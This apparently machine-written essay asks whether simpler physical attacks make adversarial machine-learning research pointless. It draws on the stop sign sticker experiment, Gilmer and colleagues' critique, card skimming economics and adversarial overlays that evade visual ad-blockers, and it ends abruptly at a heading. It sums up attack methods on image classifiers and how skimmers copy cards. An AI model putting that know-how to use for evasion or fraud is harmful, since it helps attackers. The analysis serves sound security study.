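# Do easier ways to cause harm make an attack on machine learning not worth studying?

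## The stop sign example and the argument built on it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can attack systems that learn from data and how designers can protect those systems. Much of the work concerns image recognition. Some researchers alter a picture, or an object in front of a camera, until a trained model labels it wrongly, and others try to build models that resist such changes. Critics raise a practical objection, the easier-alternative argument, that an attacker who really wanted to cause the same harm would do something simpler. Some conclude that the elaborate attack is not worth defending against, and others that nobody should study it. The standard example is a stop sign. An attacker could compute a pattern of stickers that makes a vision system label the sign as a speed limit, but it would be easier to push the sign over.

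### Adversarial examples, threat models and attack cost

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), a critique of the field by researchers at Google Brain and Princeton, takes this definition from earlier work by Ian Goodfellow and others. The definition doesn't limit how the input looks. The paper gives the example of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. Users fooled it with photographs of such things as a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Those photographs are also adversarial examples if someone submitted them to make the app fail.

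Most papers on defences mean something narrower. They begin with an image that the model labels correctly and let the attacker add a small perturbation, which is a change to the pixel values with a cap on its size. Write x for the original image, y for its correct label, f for the model and δ for the perturbation. The attacker looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the cap. There are three usual ways of measuring ‖δ‖, which Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field, set out: the number of altered pixels, the straight-line distance between the two images, and the largest change to any one pixel. The interest in small perturbations goes back to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that a change too slight for most people to notice could flip the label of an image that a leading model had handled correctly. Researchers usually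 score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still handles correctly under a specified attack.

These measures only roughly match what people see. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel makes almost no visible difference, yet for most images it counts as a large perturbation by any of these measures.

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker may want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label. He may know everything about the model, including its internal weights (the white-box setting), or he may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs (the black-box setting). He may be limited to small changes to pixels or to altering the surface of a sign, or he may be free to submit any input he likes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and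 colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to the OECD's catalogue entry on it (2026).

The comparison with simpler attacks uses two more terms. A route is one way of reaching the attacker's goal, whether or not it involves machine learning. Attack cost is the money, time and skill a route requires, plus the risk of failure or of being caught. People can easily quote one part of this cost as if it were the whole. The researchers who made the stop sign stickers describe their techniques as low-cost, while Gilmer and colleagues object that the same attack takes a lot of effort and expertise. Both are right, because the paper and printing cost very little but few people know how to design the pattern.

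### The sticker attack of 2017

The doctored street sign is perhaps the most common scenario that papers on defences use to explain why the work matters. The best-known experiment with one is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). Its threat model assumes that the attacker has no control over the car's own systems but can alter objects in the car's view. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti, on the theory that people often see vandalised signs and ignore them.

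Earlier attacks had mostly altered a digital image, where the attacker controls every pixel. A real sign is harder. The camera sees it from changing distances and angles, the background is out of the attacker's hands, a sensor may miss faint changes altogether, and printers get colours wrong. The team's method searches for a single pattern δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over photographs xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

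M is a mask that confines the pattern to certain patches of the sign. The first term keeps the pattern small, and λ sets its weight. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In the last term, J measures how far the model's output is from y*, the label the attacker wants. The search averages J over many pictures of the sign, and Tᵢ transforms the pattern to fit each one. Some of the pictures are real photographs taken from different positions, and others have artificial changes in brightness and framing. To decide where the patches should go, the team first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes, then put the stickers where those changes gathered.

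The paper also circulates as *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017). The researchers built two classifiers, models that assign a label to an image of a sign, and tested the attack on them in the lab and from a moving car. They trained one classifier on 17 common American signs, and it labelled 91% of its test images correctly. They trained the other on a German collection, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and it reached 95.7%. In the lab, they photographed the doctored sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label and had labelled a clean sign correctly from the same spot. In the field test, they filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving towards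 it along a straight track at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame.

Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the first classifier return "Speed Limit 45" in every lab photograph and in 84.8% of the frames from the moving car. They made the second classifier return its target, "Speed Limit 80", in 80% of the lab photographs and 87.5% of the frames from the car. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering succeeded less often, at 66.67% in the lab. Some successes were narrow. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the first classifier gave the speed limit a confidence of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

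The attacker had several advantages in these tests. The researchers had full access to both models and cropped each image by hand so that the sign sat where the method expected it. When they let the crop vary, the average rate at which the attack produced the chosen label fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, though the classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases. A self-driving car also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene before labelling it. *Adversarial camera stickers*, a later paper on a related attack, credits Lu and colleagues with showing that these signs did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an extension of their own method did work on a detector.

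The car in the experiment only carried the phone, and tests on commercial cars came later. In a list of questions and answers quoted in Fortune's *Researchers show how simple stickers could trick self driving cars* (2017), the team wrote that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars." The experiment is good evidence that a printed pattern can keep working as distance and angle change, but it provides hardly any evidence about crashes.

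### Knocking the sign over

On 11 August 2017 the security writer Bruce Schneier posted the sticker paper's abstract on his blog, under the heading *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (Schneier on Security, 2017). Less than an hour and a half later, a reader signing as Harald K. objected that a teenage prankster would need some knowledge of the target model and a good deal of computing power to copy the attack. The same teenager could cause far more mayhem by swapping signs by hand or dropping things from bridges, he wrote, and he doubted that teenagers would bother. Quartz, covering an earlier stage of the same dispute, had suggested that a black marker and some poster board might work as well as a carefully computed attack.

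Another reader of the blog recalled a 1997 *Washington Post* report about three friends who, while out drinking, stole several highway signs to decorate their mobile home. Soon afterwards, a car drove through an intersection where the stop sign was missing, and a truck hit it from the side, killing three teenagers. Removing a sign is easy, and it could kill people long before self-driving cars were a concern. But the thieves weren't trying to cause a crash, so the case doesn't show what method someone with that aim would choose.

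Gilmer and colleagues set out the objection carefully a year later. They imagine an attacker who wants to make self-driving cars crash by altering an intersection with a stop sign. This attacker has little or no reason to be subtle. He can deface the sign or change anything around it, and the 2017 stickers were themselves "far from subtle". Covering more of the sign with a picture of another sign, putting a bag over it or knocking it down would all take less effort and expertise than computing stickers.

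Beside a photograph of a toppled stop sign, they argue that knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning. They say it would be "100% successful", whatever the lighting, camera angle or image size, while a subtle pattern may fail against a deployed system. They add that it already happens "in the wild". They make the claims about success and real-world occurrence only for the push, and claim only that the bag is easier. They tested neither route, so all of this rests on common sense and one photograph. Common sense is enough to support the claim that a push is easier than a computed sticker. The claim of "100% successful" needs more support, because a sign lying in the grass has certainly not been mistaken for a speed limit sign, and whether the car then crashes depends on the rest of the car.

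That last point leads to a second objection, which readers often confuse with the first. Signs blow over in the wind, some intersections lack a sign they ought to have, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A self-driving car has to handle all this safely even when nobody is attacking it, so its designers must already build controls that survive an error in sign detection. In 2017, a reader called Jeremy concluded on Schneier's blog that a car that does not crash when somebody removes a sign should not crash when somebody alters it. His argument does not depend on attackers preferring the easier method. It requires only that the fix for a removed sign also work for an altered one, which assumes that a car that can cope with no sign can cope with a false one.

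The same comparison applies to other examples from papers on defences. One paper imagined a driver who alters his licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a clear spray that overexposes the photograph would work better, because it also defeats the human who reviews the picture. Another imagined a cheque that a bank's software reads as a larger sum. Cheque fraud is already common without fooling any model, and a mismatch between the image and the amount would only help the bank reverse the payment sooner. In a third example, an intruder wears patterned glasses to pass as somebody else at a checkpoint with face recognition. If there is also a guard, a good prosthetic disguise would work better, since it deceives both. In these cases the simpler method gets past people as well as the machine, which makes them rather stronger examples than the stop sign.

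Serban and colleagues repeated the stop sign point within months and asked anyone who claims a security threat to compare the economics of the attack with those of other methods. Schneier described a different easier route, an attack on ordinary software, in an essay for the May 2020 issue of *IEEE Computer* that he reposted in February 2023 as *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security). A vision system matches images to labels that people have supplied, so an intruder who breaks in can swap "stop" and "45 mi/h" without touching the model, and the software cannot detect the change. Schneier calls this "far easier" than designing stickers, and adds that it will remain a problem even after somebody builds a model that no sticker can fool.

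Schneier supports this with the history of cryptography. Academics have broken many ciphers, but except in special cases, attackers bypass the mathematics because everything around it is much less secure. He knows both fields and the analogy is reasonable, but it does not establish how much skill or risk a given attack involves. Breaking into the computers that hold a car's software takes skill and is risky. Schneier later acknowledges that attacking a model through its normal inputs is "much safer" than actively hacking the network it runs on. So the label swap is easier for an intruder who has the right skills and accepts the risk, but it may be the hardest route for a teenager at a crossroads.

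### The argument in five steps

Put together, the comments, the paper and the essay suggest an argument of this shape:

1. An easier route does the same harm.
2. Attackers take the easiest route.
3. That route will stay the easiest.
4. So a defence against the harder attack is worth little.
5. So the attack is not worth studying.

Few people state all five claims. Usually someone mentions the bag or the push and leaves listeners to fill in the rest, which they do to different degrees. Some conclude only that nobody will use the attack. To hold today, that conclusion needs the first two claims, that an easier route does the same damage and that attackers will choose it. To hold in the future, it also needs the third, because attacks can become easier. A pattern that took a research team months to make may later be a free download.

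Others conclude that nobody needs to defend against the attack. This is a judgement about how designers should spend their time, and a forecast of what attackers will do isn't enough to support it. A defence that takes little effort might be worth having even if the attack is unlikely, and a defence against a likely attack might be useless if the attacker can switch to another route with no extra effort. The fourth step needs an account of what the defence achieves while the other route is open.

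The argument gives even less support to its strongest conclusion, that nobody should study the attack. That conclusion follows from the fourth step only if better defences are the only thing the research could produce. Schneier accepts most of the earlier steps but rejects this conclusion. "I am not advocating that we stop developing new adversarial ML attacks," he writes in the same essay, and his reason is that the attacks teach people how the systems work.

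### What Gilmer and colleagues hold

The picture of the toppled stop sign is sometimes cited to show that adversarial examples aren't worth studying, but Gilmer and colleagues, who used it, make a narrower claim. They accept that attackers have an easier route in the stop sign case, and they expect attackers to prefer it. They also point to other settings where people do attack automated detectors, often learned ones, because they have something to gain. Spammers draw images from scratch to get past filters. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the video, or film a television screen, to evade copyright detection. Malware authors rewrite their code. Gilmer and colleagues want more research on these attacks.

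They question one narrow threat model, in which the attacker receives an image at random and must alter it so slightly that no human could tell. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would face that restriction and could not find a compelling one, though they add that a realistic case may yet emerge. They never claim that the easy route will stay easy, so the argument's third step is not theirs.

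They count well over fifty papers on defences that adopted much the same rules, with a cap on the perturbation and a score for surviving it. Many of those papers presented the result as a gain in security. They argue that more robustness of this kind has "no clear relationship to security" unless one knows what attackers can and cannot do. It can even reduce security, because many of the defences they reviewed made more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended model does. An attacker could simply submit unaltered images and wait for an error, which they call the test set attack. In their view, a stop sign classifier that resists invisible changes but misses more unaltered signs is not obviously an improvement.

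This is weaker than the fourth step, because it counts only against defences whose threat model nobody has justified. One of the paper's figures, taken from earlier work that Goodfellow co-wrote, gives a numerical case for one defence, which does better than the undefended model if attackers of the specified type appear at least 7.1% of the time. The paper also accepts that improving a classifier can be useful as one layer among several.

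They reject the fifth step. They recommend that researchers who study small perturbations either adopt a realistic threat model or give a different reason for the work, probably one unrelated to security. Errors that an adversary finds are still errors and "are worth removing if possible". Goodfellow, one of the five authors, who wrote much of the earliest work on adversarial examples, adds in a footnote that research on small perturbations can be useful basic science with later consequences for security. Researchers still work on doctored signs. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (Etim and Szefer, 2025) pursues a single perturbation that would work across many traffic sign images, where earlier attacks often needed a new one for each. If that succeeds, it will reduce some of the effort that made the sticker seem a foolish choice compared with pushing the sign over.

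Even the first step of their argument is conditional. They write that an easier way to reach the attacker's goal is a sign that the adversarial example game "might not capture something important" about security for that system, so the argument depends on what the goal is. Their attacker wants to make cars crash at an intersection, and for that purpose knocking the sign down may work as well as making it misleading. An attacker who wanted the sign to keep looking normal to every human driver would have to compare the difficulty of the methods again.

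## Whether the easier route does the same harm: card skimming and card theft

A thief can take money from a stranger's bank account by stealing the stranger's card, which requires no special equipment and very little knowledge. Some criminals instead copy cards with hidden electronic readers, a crime called skimming. Skimming is slower, more technical and more expensive than stealing a card, so the objection to the stop sign stickers seems to apply here too. But since some criminals still choose to skim, stealing the card must have some disadvantage for them. Identifying that disadvantage gives a way to test the first step of the easier-alternative argument, the claim that an easier route does the same harm.

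### How a skimmer copies a card

The magnetic stripe on a bank card stores account details that stay the same from one payment to the next, so anyone who records them once can write them onto another card. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, describes how criminals fix disguised readers to the card slots of cash machines and of unattended terminals, such as ticket machines at railway stations and car parks. The hidden reader records the details as the card goes in, while the machine works as usual and the customer leaves with the card. The criminal then writes the data to a blank card, which he or an accomplice uses, typically in a country that has yet to adopt chip and PIN.

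To withdraw cash, a skimmer also needs the PIN. Skimmers usually get it from a fake keypad that records the digits, according to *Hand Me Your PIN!* (Cardaioli, Cecconello and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies a different method, in which a hidden camera films the customer's hand and a model that the attacker has trained on a similar keypad infers which keys the hand pressed, even if the customer covers it with the other hand. The attacker need not be present, because he can collect the video later or have the camera send it to him. A pickpocket also needs the PIN to withdraw cash, although it matters less if he only wants to shop with the card. Cardaioli and colleagues point out that somebody could combine the camera with stealing the card.

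### Skimming and theft compared

The clearest difference is the number of victims. A pickpocket has to get close to each person and succeed each time. A skimming device records the card of everyone who uses a card machine until someone removes the device, which could mean dozens of cards a day on a busy machine.

The owner of a stolen card may notice within minutes, and will notice the next time he wants to pay with it. He then cancels it. The owner of a skimmed card still has it, and may learn of the copy only when a strange payment shows up on his account. This gives the criminal time to copy many cards and use them all at once, somewhere far away, before any bank sees a pattern.

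Skimming also exposes the thief less to his victims. A pickpocket is within arm's reach of every victim, any of whom might grab him or remember his face. A skimmer visits the machine once to fit the device and again to collect it, and customers have no reason to look at him. As with stolen cards, somebody must still use the copies, often in front of a camera.

The difference in how easily the two crimes can be traced is less one-sided. The victim of a theft can often tell the police roughly when and where it happened, whereas with skimming the bank has to find the one machine that all the defrauded customers used. But a card skimmer, unlike a pickpocket, leaves a device at the scene, perhaps with fingerprints on it, and the machine's camera may have filmed him fitting it.

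A thief who skims cards can move his device to another machine and reuse it, while a stolen card is worthless once its owner cancels it. But he can lose his whole investment if staff spot the device.

Stealing a card takes less skill than skimming one. UK Finance describes the usual methods of theft as "low tech", citing distraction thefts and devices that trap the card inside a cash machine. Someone skimming cards has to build or buy a reader, write the copied data onto blank cards, get the PINs, and often find a partner abroad.

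### A worked example

Card skimming can be more profitable than card theft even when each card costs more to obtain. Suppose a pickpocket steals five cards a day at a cost of £2 each, while a skimmer copies sixty a day at £20 each, including the full cost of the device. Each working card yields £250, whether stolen or copied. All five stolen cards work, but only forty of the copies do. The other twenty fail because the PIN is missing or the bank refuses the payment.

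For the risks, suppose that each theft carries a 0.4% chance of arrest and each attempt to use a card a further 0.1%. Fitting the device carries a 2% chance and removing it another 2%. With chances this small, simple addition is close enough. If n is the number of cards obtained, k the cost of each, w the number that work, g the yield of a working card and p the chance of arrest in percentage points, then

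earnings per point of risk = (w × g − n × k) / p

| | Theft | Skimming |
|---|---|---|
| Cards obtained in a day (n) | 5 | 60 |
| Cost per card (k) | £2 | £20 |
| Cards that work (w) | 5 | 40 |
| Earnings after costs | £1,240 | £8,800 |
| Chance of arrest (p) | 2.5% | 10% |
| Earnings per point of risk | £496 | £880 |

Theft costs a tenth as much per card as skimming, and the pickpocket is less likely to be arrested on any given day. But he would have to work for just over seven days to earn what the skimmer makes in one, and his total risk of arrest over that time would be about 18%, compared with 10% for the skimmer's single day.

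Theft is better for the criminal if 24 or fewer of the sixty copies work. Theft also suits someone who would be happy with £1,000 and wants the smallest chance of arrest. The example shows only that the cheaper method per card is not always better for the criminal, and that the answer depends on quantities an outsider would find hard to guess.

### What the official figures show

The £250 yield is close to the real average in Britain. In 2025, UK Finance recorded losses of £4.7 million across 18,477 cases of counterfeit cards, and £109.8 million across 449,189 cases of lost or stolen cards. That is about £254 for each counterfeit card and £244 for each lost or stolen one. Since a copied card yielded little more than a stolen one, any advantage to skimming must come from getting more cards or getting them at lower risk.

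In total, though, lost and stolen cards cost about 23 times as much as counterfeits. This supports the view that the easier route does as much harm, with two qualifications. First, the category includes cards that people dropped, and it counts stolen cards used online as well as in shops. Second, most cards that British criminals now skim have chips, which limits where a copy will work. Lost or stolen cards are also the main method of fraud for non-remote payments in the European Union, according to a summary of EU payment data by the law firm PwC Legal.

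The United States shows the opposite pattern. A February 2026 briefing from the Kansas City Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, compared 2023 fraud rates on debit cards, excluding prepaid cards. The rates are in basis points, where one basis point is a dollar of fraud for every $10,000 spent with the card present. On dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, the rate was 8.0 basis points for counterfeit cards and 4.8 for lost or stolen cards. On single-message networks, such as Star and Pulse, both rates were 2.2. The two kinds of network handle nearly equal shares of card-present spending, so counterfeit cards caused roughly one and a half times as much fraud overall as lost and stolen cards.

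The PIN may be part of the reason. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, the official report behind these rates, explains that dual-message networks traditionally handled payments that customers approved with a signature, while single-message networks handled payments approved with a PIN. Where a signature is enough, a skimmer doesn't need the camera or the fake keypad. This is only suggestive, because the networks differ in other ways and the old division is less clear than it was.

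These figures show that the simpler crime has not made the other disappear, and that which of the two does more damage can differ by country. They don't measure profit, since a bank's or shop's loss is not the same as a criminal's gain, and they don't count how many people committed each crime.

### When one route can replace another

The comparison suggests a general test. Two routes are substitutes only if they match on four points:

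- scale, meaning how many victims the attacker can reach and for how long
- secrecy, meaning who notices and how soon
- choice of victim
- risk of arrest

The last of these is part of attack cost, but it should be considered separately because people who call a route "easy" usually mean only that it takes little effort and skill.

"Match" has to mean that the easier route does well enough on each point for what the attacker wants. It can do better, and it can do worse on something he doesn't care about. One route can also match another without the reverse being true. A pickpocket can't supply a gang that wants sixty cards by the evening, and a skimmer can't readily supply someone who wants a particular person's card, because he gets the cards of whoever uses the machine.

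The test is useless unless the researcher states the attacker's goal. Any two crimes differ somewhere, so a researcher who demanded a perfect match could defend any attack against the objection. They could also invent an attacker whose goal only the clever method achieves. The critics' own standard is a fair guard against this. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to weigh how easy an attack is against how effective it is, and to base the attacker's goal on a real system. A researcher who says an attacker needs secrecy should be able to say what the attacker gains from it.

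### A bag over the sign and a sticker on it

An attacker who wants a crash at one intersection, and does not care who is in it, is better served by the easier route. Putting a bag over the stop sign or pushing it down meets all his needs. It has to work for only a few hours, and it also affects human drivers, which helps him. Pushing the sign down might even be safer for him than using a sticker, because a fallen sign looks like the work of the wind or a careless driver, while a computed pattern is evidence of planning once somebody recognises it. This is the attacker the critics had in mind.

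Now suppose he wants one manufacturer's cars to run stop signs repeatedly over several weeks, perhaps to ruin the firm's reputation. A bag over the sign would work badly because human drivers would see it at once, and one of them would remove it or call the council. Until then it would endanger everybody, so the accidents would not be limited to one make of car. A sticker that people take for graffiti could stay up much longer and would mislead only cars whose software it fools. The bag and the sticker are no longer substitutes, because they differ in secrecy, choice of victim and scale.

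How much weight this deserves depends on whether people would really leave the sticker alone and whether anybody wants to carry out such an attack. Nobody in the dispute has shown either. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that people would leave the sticker alone, but their road test could not check how other drivers or road crews react. Gilmer and colleagues deny only that the attacker strictly needs subtlety. They concede that it will strengthen the attack in some cases, and that a less noticeable change may give the attacker better deniability or more time before detection.

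### The cheque, the number plate and the glasses

Gilmer and colleagues' other examples come out differently from one another under the same test.

Forging a cheque and altering one to mislead the bank's software both work on one cheque at a time and give the criminal the same choice of victim. A good forgery is harder to detect because it also fools the bank teller, while an altered cheque still shows the true amount to anybody who looks. That matters if the criminal needs the money to stay in the account. If he plans to withdraw it within the hour, a human check the next morning comes too late to stop him either way.

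The altered cheque may carry less risk of punishment, because a customer questioned by the bank can say that the machine misread a genuine cheque, an excuse that a forger doesn't have. Ordinary cheque fraud also often fails. According to UK Finance, British banks recorded only 795 successful cases in 2025, with losses of £4.1 million, and stopped a further £107.4 million, roughly 96% of the money that fraudsters tried to take by cheque. The altered cheque might not do any better, because the same checks might catch it too. Forgery remains the better choice for most purposes, but its advantage is smaller than it first appears.

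The simple method has a clearer advantage in the number plate case. A driver who wants to avoid tickets from traffic cameras needs something that works on every trip, that the police won't notice if they pull him over, and that defeats any person who reviews the photograph. Besides the clear spray, Gilmer and colleagues suggest a retractable cover or fake mud. Both are visible, but mud has an innocent explanation and the cover retracts at the press of a button. A pattern that only confuses the software won't stop a reviewer from reading the plate in the photograph. Their case is weakest on the spray, for which they link to a product's website but give no test.

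Spray or mud won't help a driver who wants his tickets to go to a particular neighbour, because the camera has to read the neighbour's number. But the neighbour could contest the ticket in court, where somebody would look at the photograph. A stolen or copied plate would be much more likely to fool that person, so the attacker has a simpler route even for this goal.

An intruder has reason to prefer a prosthetic mask to patterned glasses if there is a guard at the checkpoint. Gilmer and colleagues note that the guard may have orders to compare the intruder's face with the picture that the face recognition system returns, and an intruder wearing the glasses would fail that comparison. If there is no guard, the intruder can wear whatever fools the system, however odd it looks, and can choose between the two based on effort and reliability.

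Gilmer and colleagues describe the interesting case, which lies in between. A group of people banned from a venue want to get any one of their members inside. Cameras look for their faces, and guards who do not know those faces watch for anyone who behaves suspiciously or hides his face. The intruder therefore has to look like an ordinary visitor with his face uncovered. A perfect mask would work, but a guard who notices the edge of a mediocre one knows that something is wrong, whereas loud glasses do not arouse suspicion. The glasses might therefore carry less risk, provided that they work on a system whose details the group may not know. As Gilmer and colleagues stress, this case still does not support the usual research setting of tiny changes to a given picture, because the group can choose who goes in and use any disguise that looks normal.

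### Advertisements that only the software must miss

All these attackers could give up some secrecy and might still succeed. A better example for the harder route would be one where the attack must not disturb people, the attacker can't choose the starting point, and the easier method no longer works. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) say in *AdVersarial* that they have found such an example in software that blocks advertisements on web pages.

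Most ad-blockers work from lists of web addresses and fragments of page code that belong to advertisements. The sites that lose money respond by rewriting the code. Facebook, for example, keeps changing the code behind the word "Sponsored" above its advertisements, so that blockers cannot find the word but readers still see it. This is an easy route of the kind the stop sign argument describes. It needs no machine learning and works on every visitor who has the blocker, and none of them can see the change. As long as blockers rely on page code, nobody has a reason to attack an image classifier instead.

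Developers of ad blockers therefore began to analyze pages as images. Adblock Plus, a popular blocker, announced a project called Sentinel that uses a neural network to find advertisements in screenshots. Scrambling a page's code doesn't defeat such a system, because the page looks the same once the browser has drawn it. A publisher can only evade detection by changing the page's appearance, which readers also see.

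Tramèr and colleagues tested attacks on seven visual detectors. Because Sentinel was not public, they trained a network of the same design on screenshots of news sites. The publisher's attack covers the whole page with an almost transparent pattern, made by tiling a 20-kilobyte image. They searched for a pattern that lowered the detector's confidence across 200 screenshots, then tested it on 20 screenshots from ten other news sites, which contained 30 visible advertisements. The detector missed six of the advertisements without the attack and all 30 with it. An ad network can alter its own advertisements but not the page around them. Even so, a single pattern for all advertisements on the BBC's site succeeded 95% of the time.

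They present this as an answer to Gilmer and colleagues, and call ad-blocking "a perfect example" of a case where the narrow threat model fits. A blocker runs on the user's own computer, so the attacker can download it and study the model inside. The attacker also has to get a particular advertisement past the blocker, rather than trying new ones until one gets through, and readers should not notice anything.

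The first two reasons are strong, but the one about readers needs a qualification. Pirates who stream boxing matches can crop the picture because their viewers want the stream and will put up with it. A publisher can't count on the same tolerance from people who installed software to avoid advertisements, so he has good reason to keep the page pleasant. But a page with a faint border or a slightly odd background would still be pleasant. Tramèr and colleagues describe small pixel changes as sufficient for going unnoticed, but don't claim that they are necessary. They also report that Facebook plants false advertising labels in ordinary posts, which makes blockers remove things that users want to see, so Facebook is willing to disturb users to some extent. Publishers do need to keep the page pleasant, but this requirement is looser than a strict cap on the change to each pixel.

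Easier routes remain available here too. Tramèr and colleagues report that 30% of the 10,000 most visited sites planted fake advertisements to check whether a blocker removed them, and a site that detects a blocker can ask the visitor to turn it off. Asking takes little effort, but it isn't secret and works only on visitors who agree.

One of their attacks has no obvious equivalent that works by changing the page's code. A Facebook user uploads a doctored image next to another person's post, and the detector marks that person's post as an advertisement and hides it. The attacker doesn't control the page's code, so he can't scramble it. He might get the post removed by filing a false complaint with Facebook, but a moderator would decide, and the complaint would have his name on it.

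### Where the comparison with skimming stops

We can tell that skimming is profitable without a table of invented numbers. Criminals buy the devices and fit them, and British banks alone traced losses to more than 18,000 counterfeit cards in 2025. A new attack on a machine-learning system has no such record. People who argue for studying it can list ways it might beat the easier route, but they have to guess how often it works, how long it stays hidden and how much it earns. In the example above, changing just one of these guesses, the number of copies that work, put theft back ahead of skimming.

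The comparison is also subject to a selection effect, since skimming comes to mind because it succeeded. Criminals must have considered many ingenious schemes that would have worked less well than theft in every respect, and nobody cites those because nobody carried them out. Skimming therefore disproves the claim that an easier route always does the same harm, but it can't show that a particular attack is more like skimming than like one of those schemes.

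The ad-blocking case is partly comparable to skimming. Publishers have a clear motive, because they already pay programmers to get around blockers. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2018 that adversarial examples could work for this, but they knew of no earlier use against a real web-security system, by a publisher or anyone else. The comparison is weaker for the stop sign sticker, because there even the motive is a guess. Anyone who defends studying the sticker by comparing it with skimming still has to say who would profit from a sign that only machines misread.

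## Whether attackers take the easiest route

The next step of the easier-alternative argument is that attackers with several routes to the same harm take the easiest. Security companies have long recorded attacks, so there is evidence about this, though critics of the stop sign sticker tend to treat the claim as too obvious to need any. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary software, where people who attack for a living are easiest to observe.

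### Why most attackers reuse old methods

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes an attacker who targets huge numbers of computers and doesn't care which ones he gets into. He breaks in using exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of particular flaws in a program. A new exploit takes time and expertise, so he keeps using old ones while they still bring in enough. Much security planning assumes instead that an attacker will eventually exploit any weakness within his reach.

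Suppose he begins with exploits that work on a share θ of N computers. Owners install patches at a rate λ, so the number he can still break into after time t is

N · θ · e^(−λt)

He pays almost nothing to keep an exploit in use, but a new one costs him C before he earns anything from it. Write r for his revenue from each computer, δ for the rate at which he discounts later income, and Δθ for the extra share of computers that the new exploit would open to him. Under some simplifying assumptions, he should add it at time

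T* = (1/δ) · log[C/r − (δ/(λ+δ)) · Δθ · N]

The attacker waits longer if the exploit costs more, and less if it reaches more new computers. If the new flaw is in the same version of the same program as the old one, every computer with one flaw also has the other, so Δθ is zero and the new exploit gives the attacker no additional access.

To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used records from Symantec, an antivirus company, of attacks on more than a million computers, covering up to three years for each. They extracted the data in 2013, so it describes an older internet. They matched each attack to the flaw it targeted and examined pairs of successive attacks on similar machines. If attackers are work-averse, both attacks in a pair should usually target the same flaw. Pairs that target different versions of a program should be less common, and pairs that target two flaws in the same version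 should be very rare.

Pairs of attacks aimed at the same flaw were the most common for every kind of software. Even when the two attacks came 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. The rest of the predicted order held for plug-ins, but the results for server software were unclear. Internet Explorer seemed to contradict the model because many pairs targeted two flaws in one version. Allodi and colleagues traced this to a single pair of flaws. The published exploit for one was essentially the other's exploit with the code rearranged and the variables renamed, so the second had taken almost no work to write. This explanation is convincing, although they found it only after the prediction had failed.

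The evidence is also limited because the statistical model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit, and the records don't identify the people behind the attacks. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the same pattern could appear if only a few people knew how to write exploits, or if exploit writers had trouble finding partners. They doubt the first explanation because many sellers compete in underground exploit markets.

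Those markets also complicate the word "easiest". Most mass attackers buy or rent exploits from a shared pool instead of writing them, so an exploit that was difficult to engineer is easy for later customers to use. The study therefore supports a claim about how much money and effort a method takes this attacker today, given what he already owns and can buy, but not the claim that attackers choose whatever would have been simplest to invent. The stop sign sticker is a poor choice by either measure for now, but only the money and effort it would take him matter to the attacker.

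Allodi and colleagues mention that criminals who attack chip-and-PIN cards, which requires physical access, quickly update their small stock of exploits. They contrast these specialists with web attackers, who had used about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases.

### Attacks that have to pay on average

Most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, even though nearly everybody has a weak link, such as a reused password or a security question with a guessable answer. This is surprising if, as security experts often say, a system is only as strong as its weakest link. Florêncio and Herley offer an economic explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Somebody who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit across all his targets, including the many he gets nothing from.

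Their example is a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. The attack looks easy against that one person, but the attacker doesn't know in advance whose account it is, so he has to find out the names of many dogs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each name costs him £1 of somebody's time, and that one account in 2,000 opens and contains £500. For a million users, he would spend £1 million and collect £250,000. A method that is easy to use against one victim can therefore lose a lot of money when used against many people.

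*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* considers an attacker who puts effort into each victim individually. He reaches far fewer people than a mass attacker does, so he needs victims who are worth much more than average, and he must be able to identify them. For him, learning the name of a victim's dog to guess a password may be well worth the effort. Two competent criminals could therefore choose differently between the same two methods, and both could be right.

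This reasoning also creates a problem for anyone who cites the absence of an attack as evidence that attackers found something easier. Pushing over a stop sign is easy, but few people seem to do it to make cars crash. If nobody uses the sticker either, it may be because hardly anybody wants to cause a crash. In that case, the absence of stickers doesn't show which method someone who did want a crash would choose. The best test is a setting where people clearly do want to defeat a machine-learning model.

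### The phishing pages of July 2022

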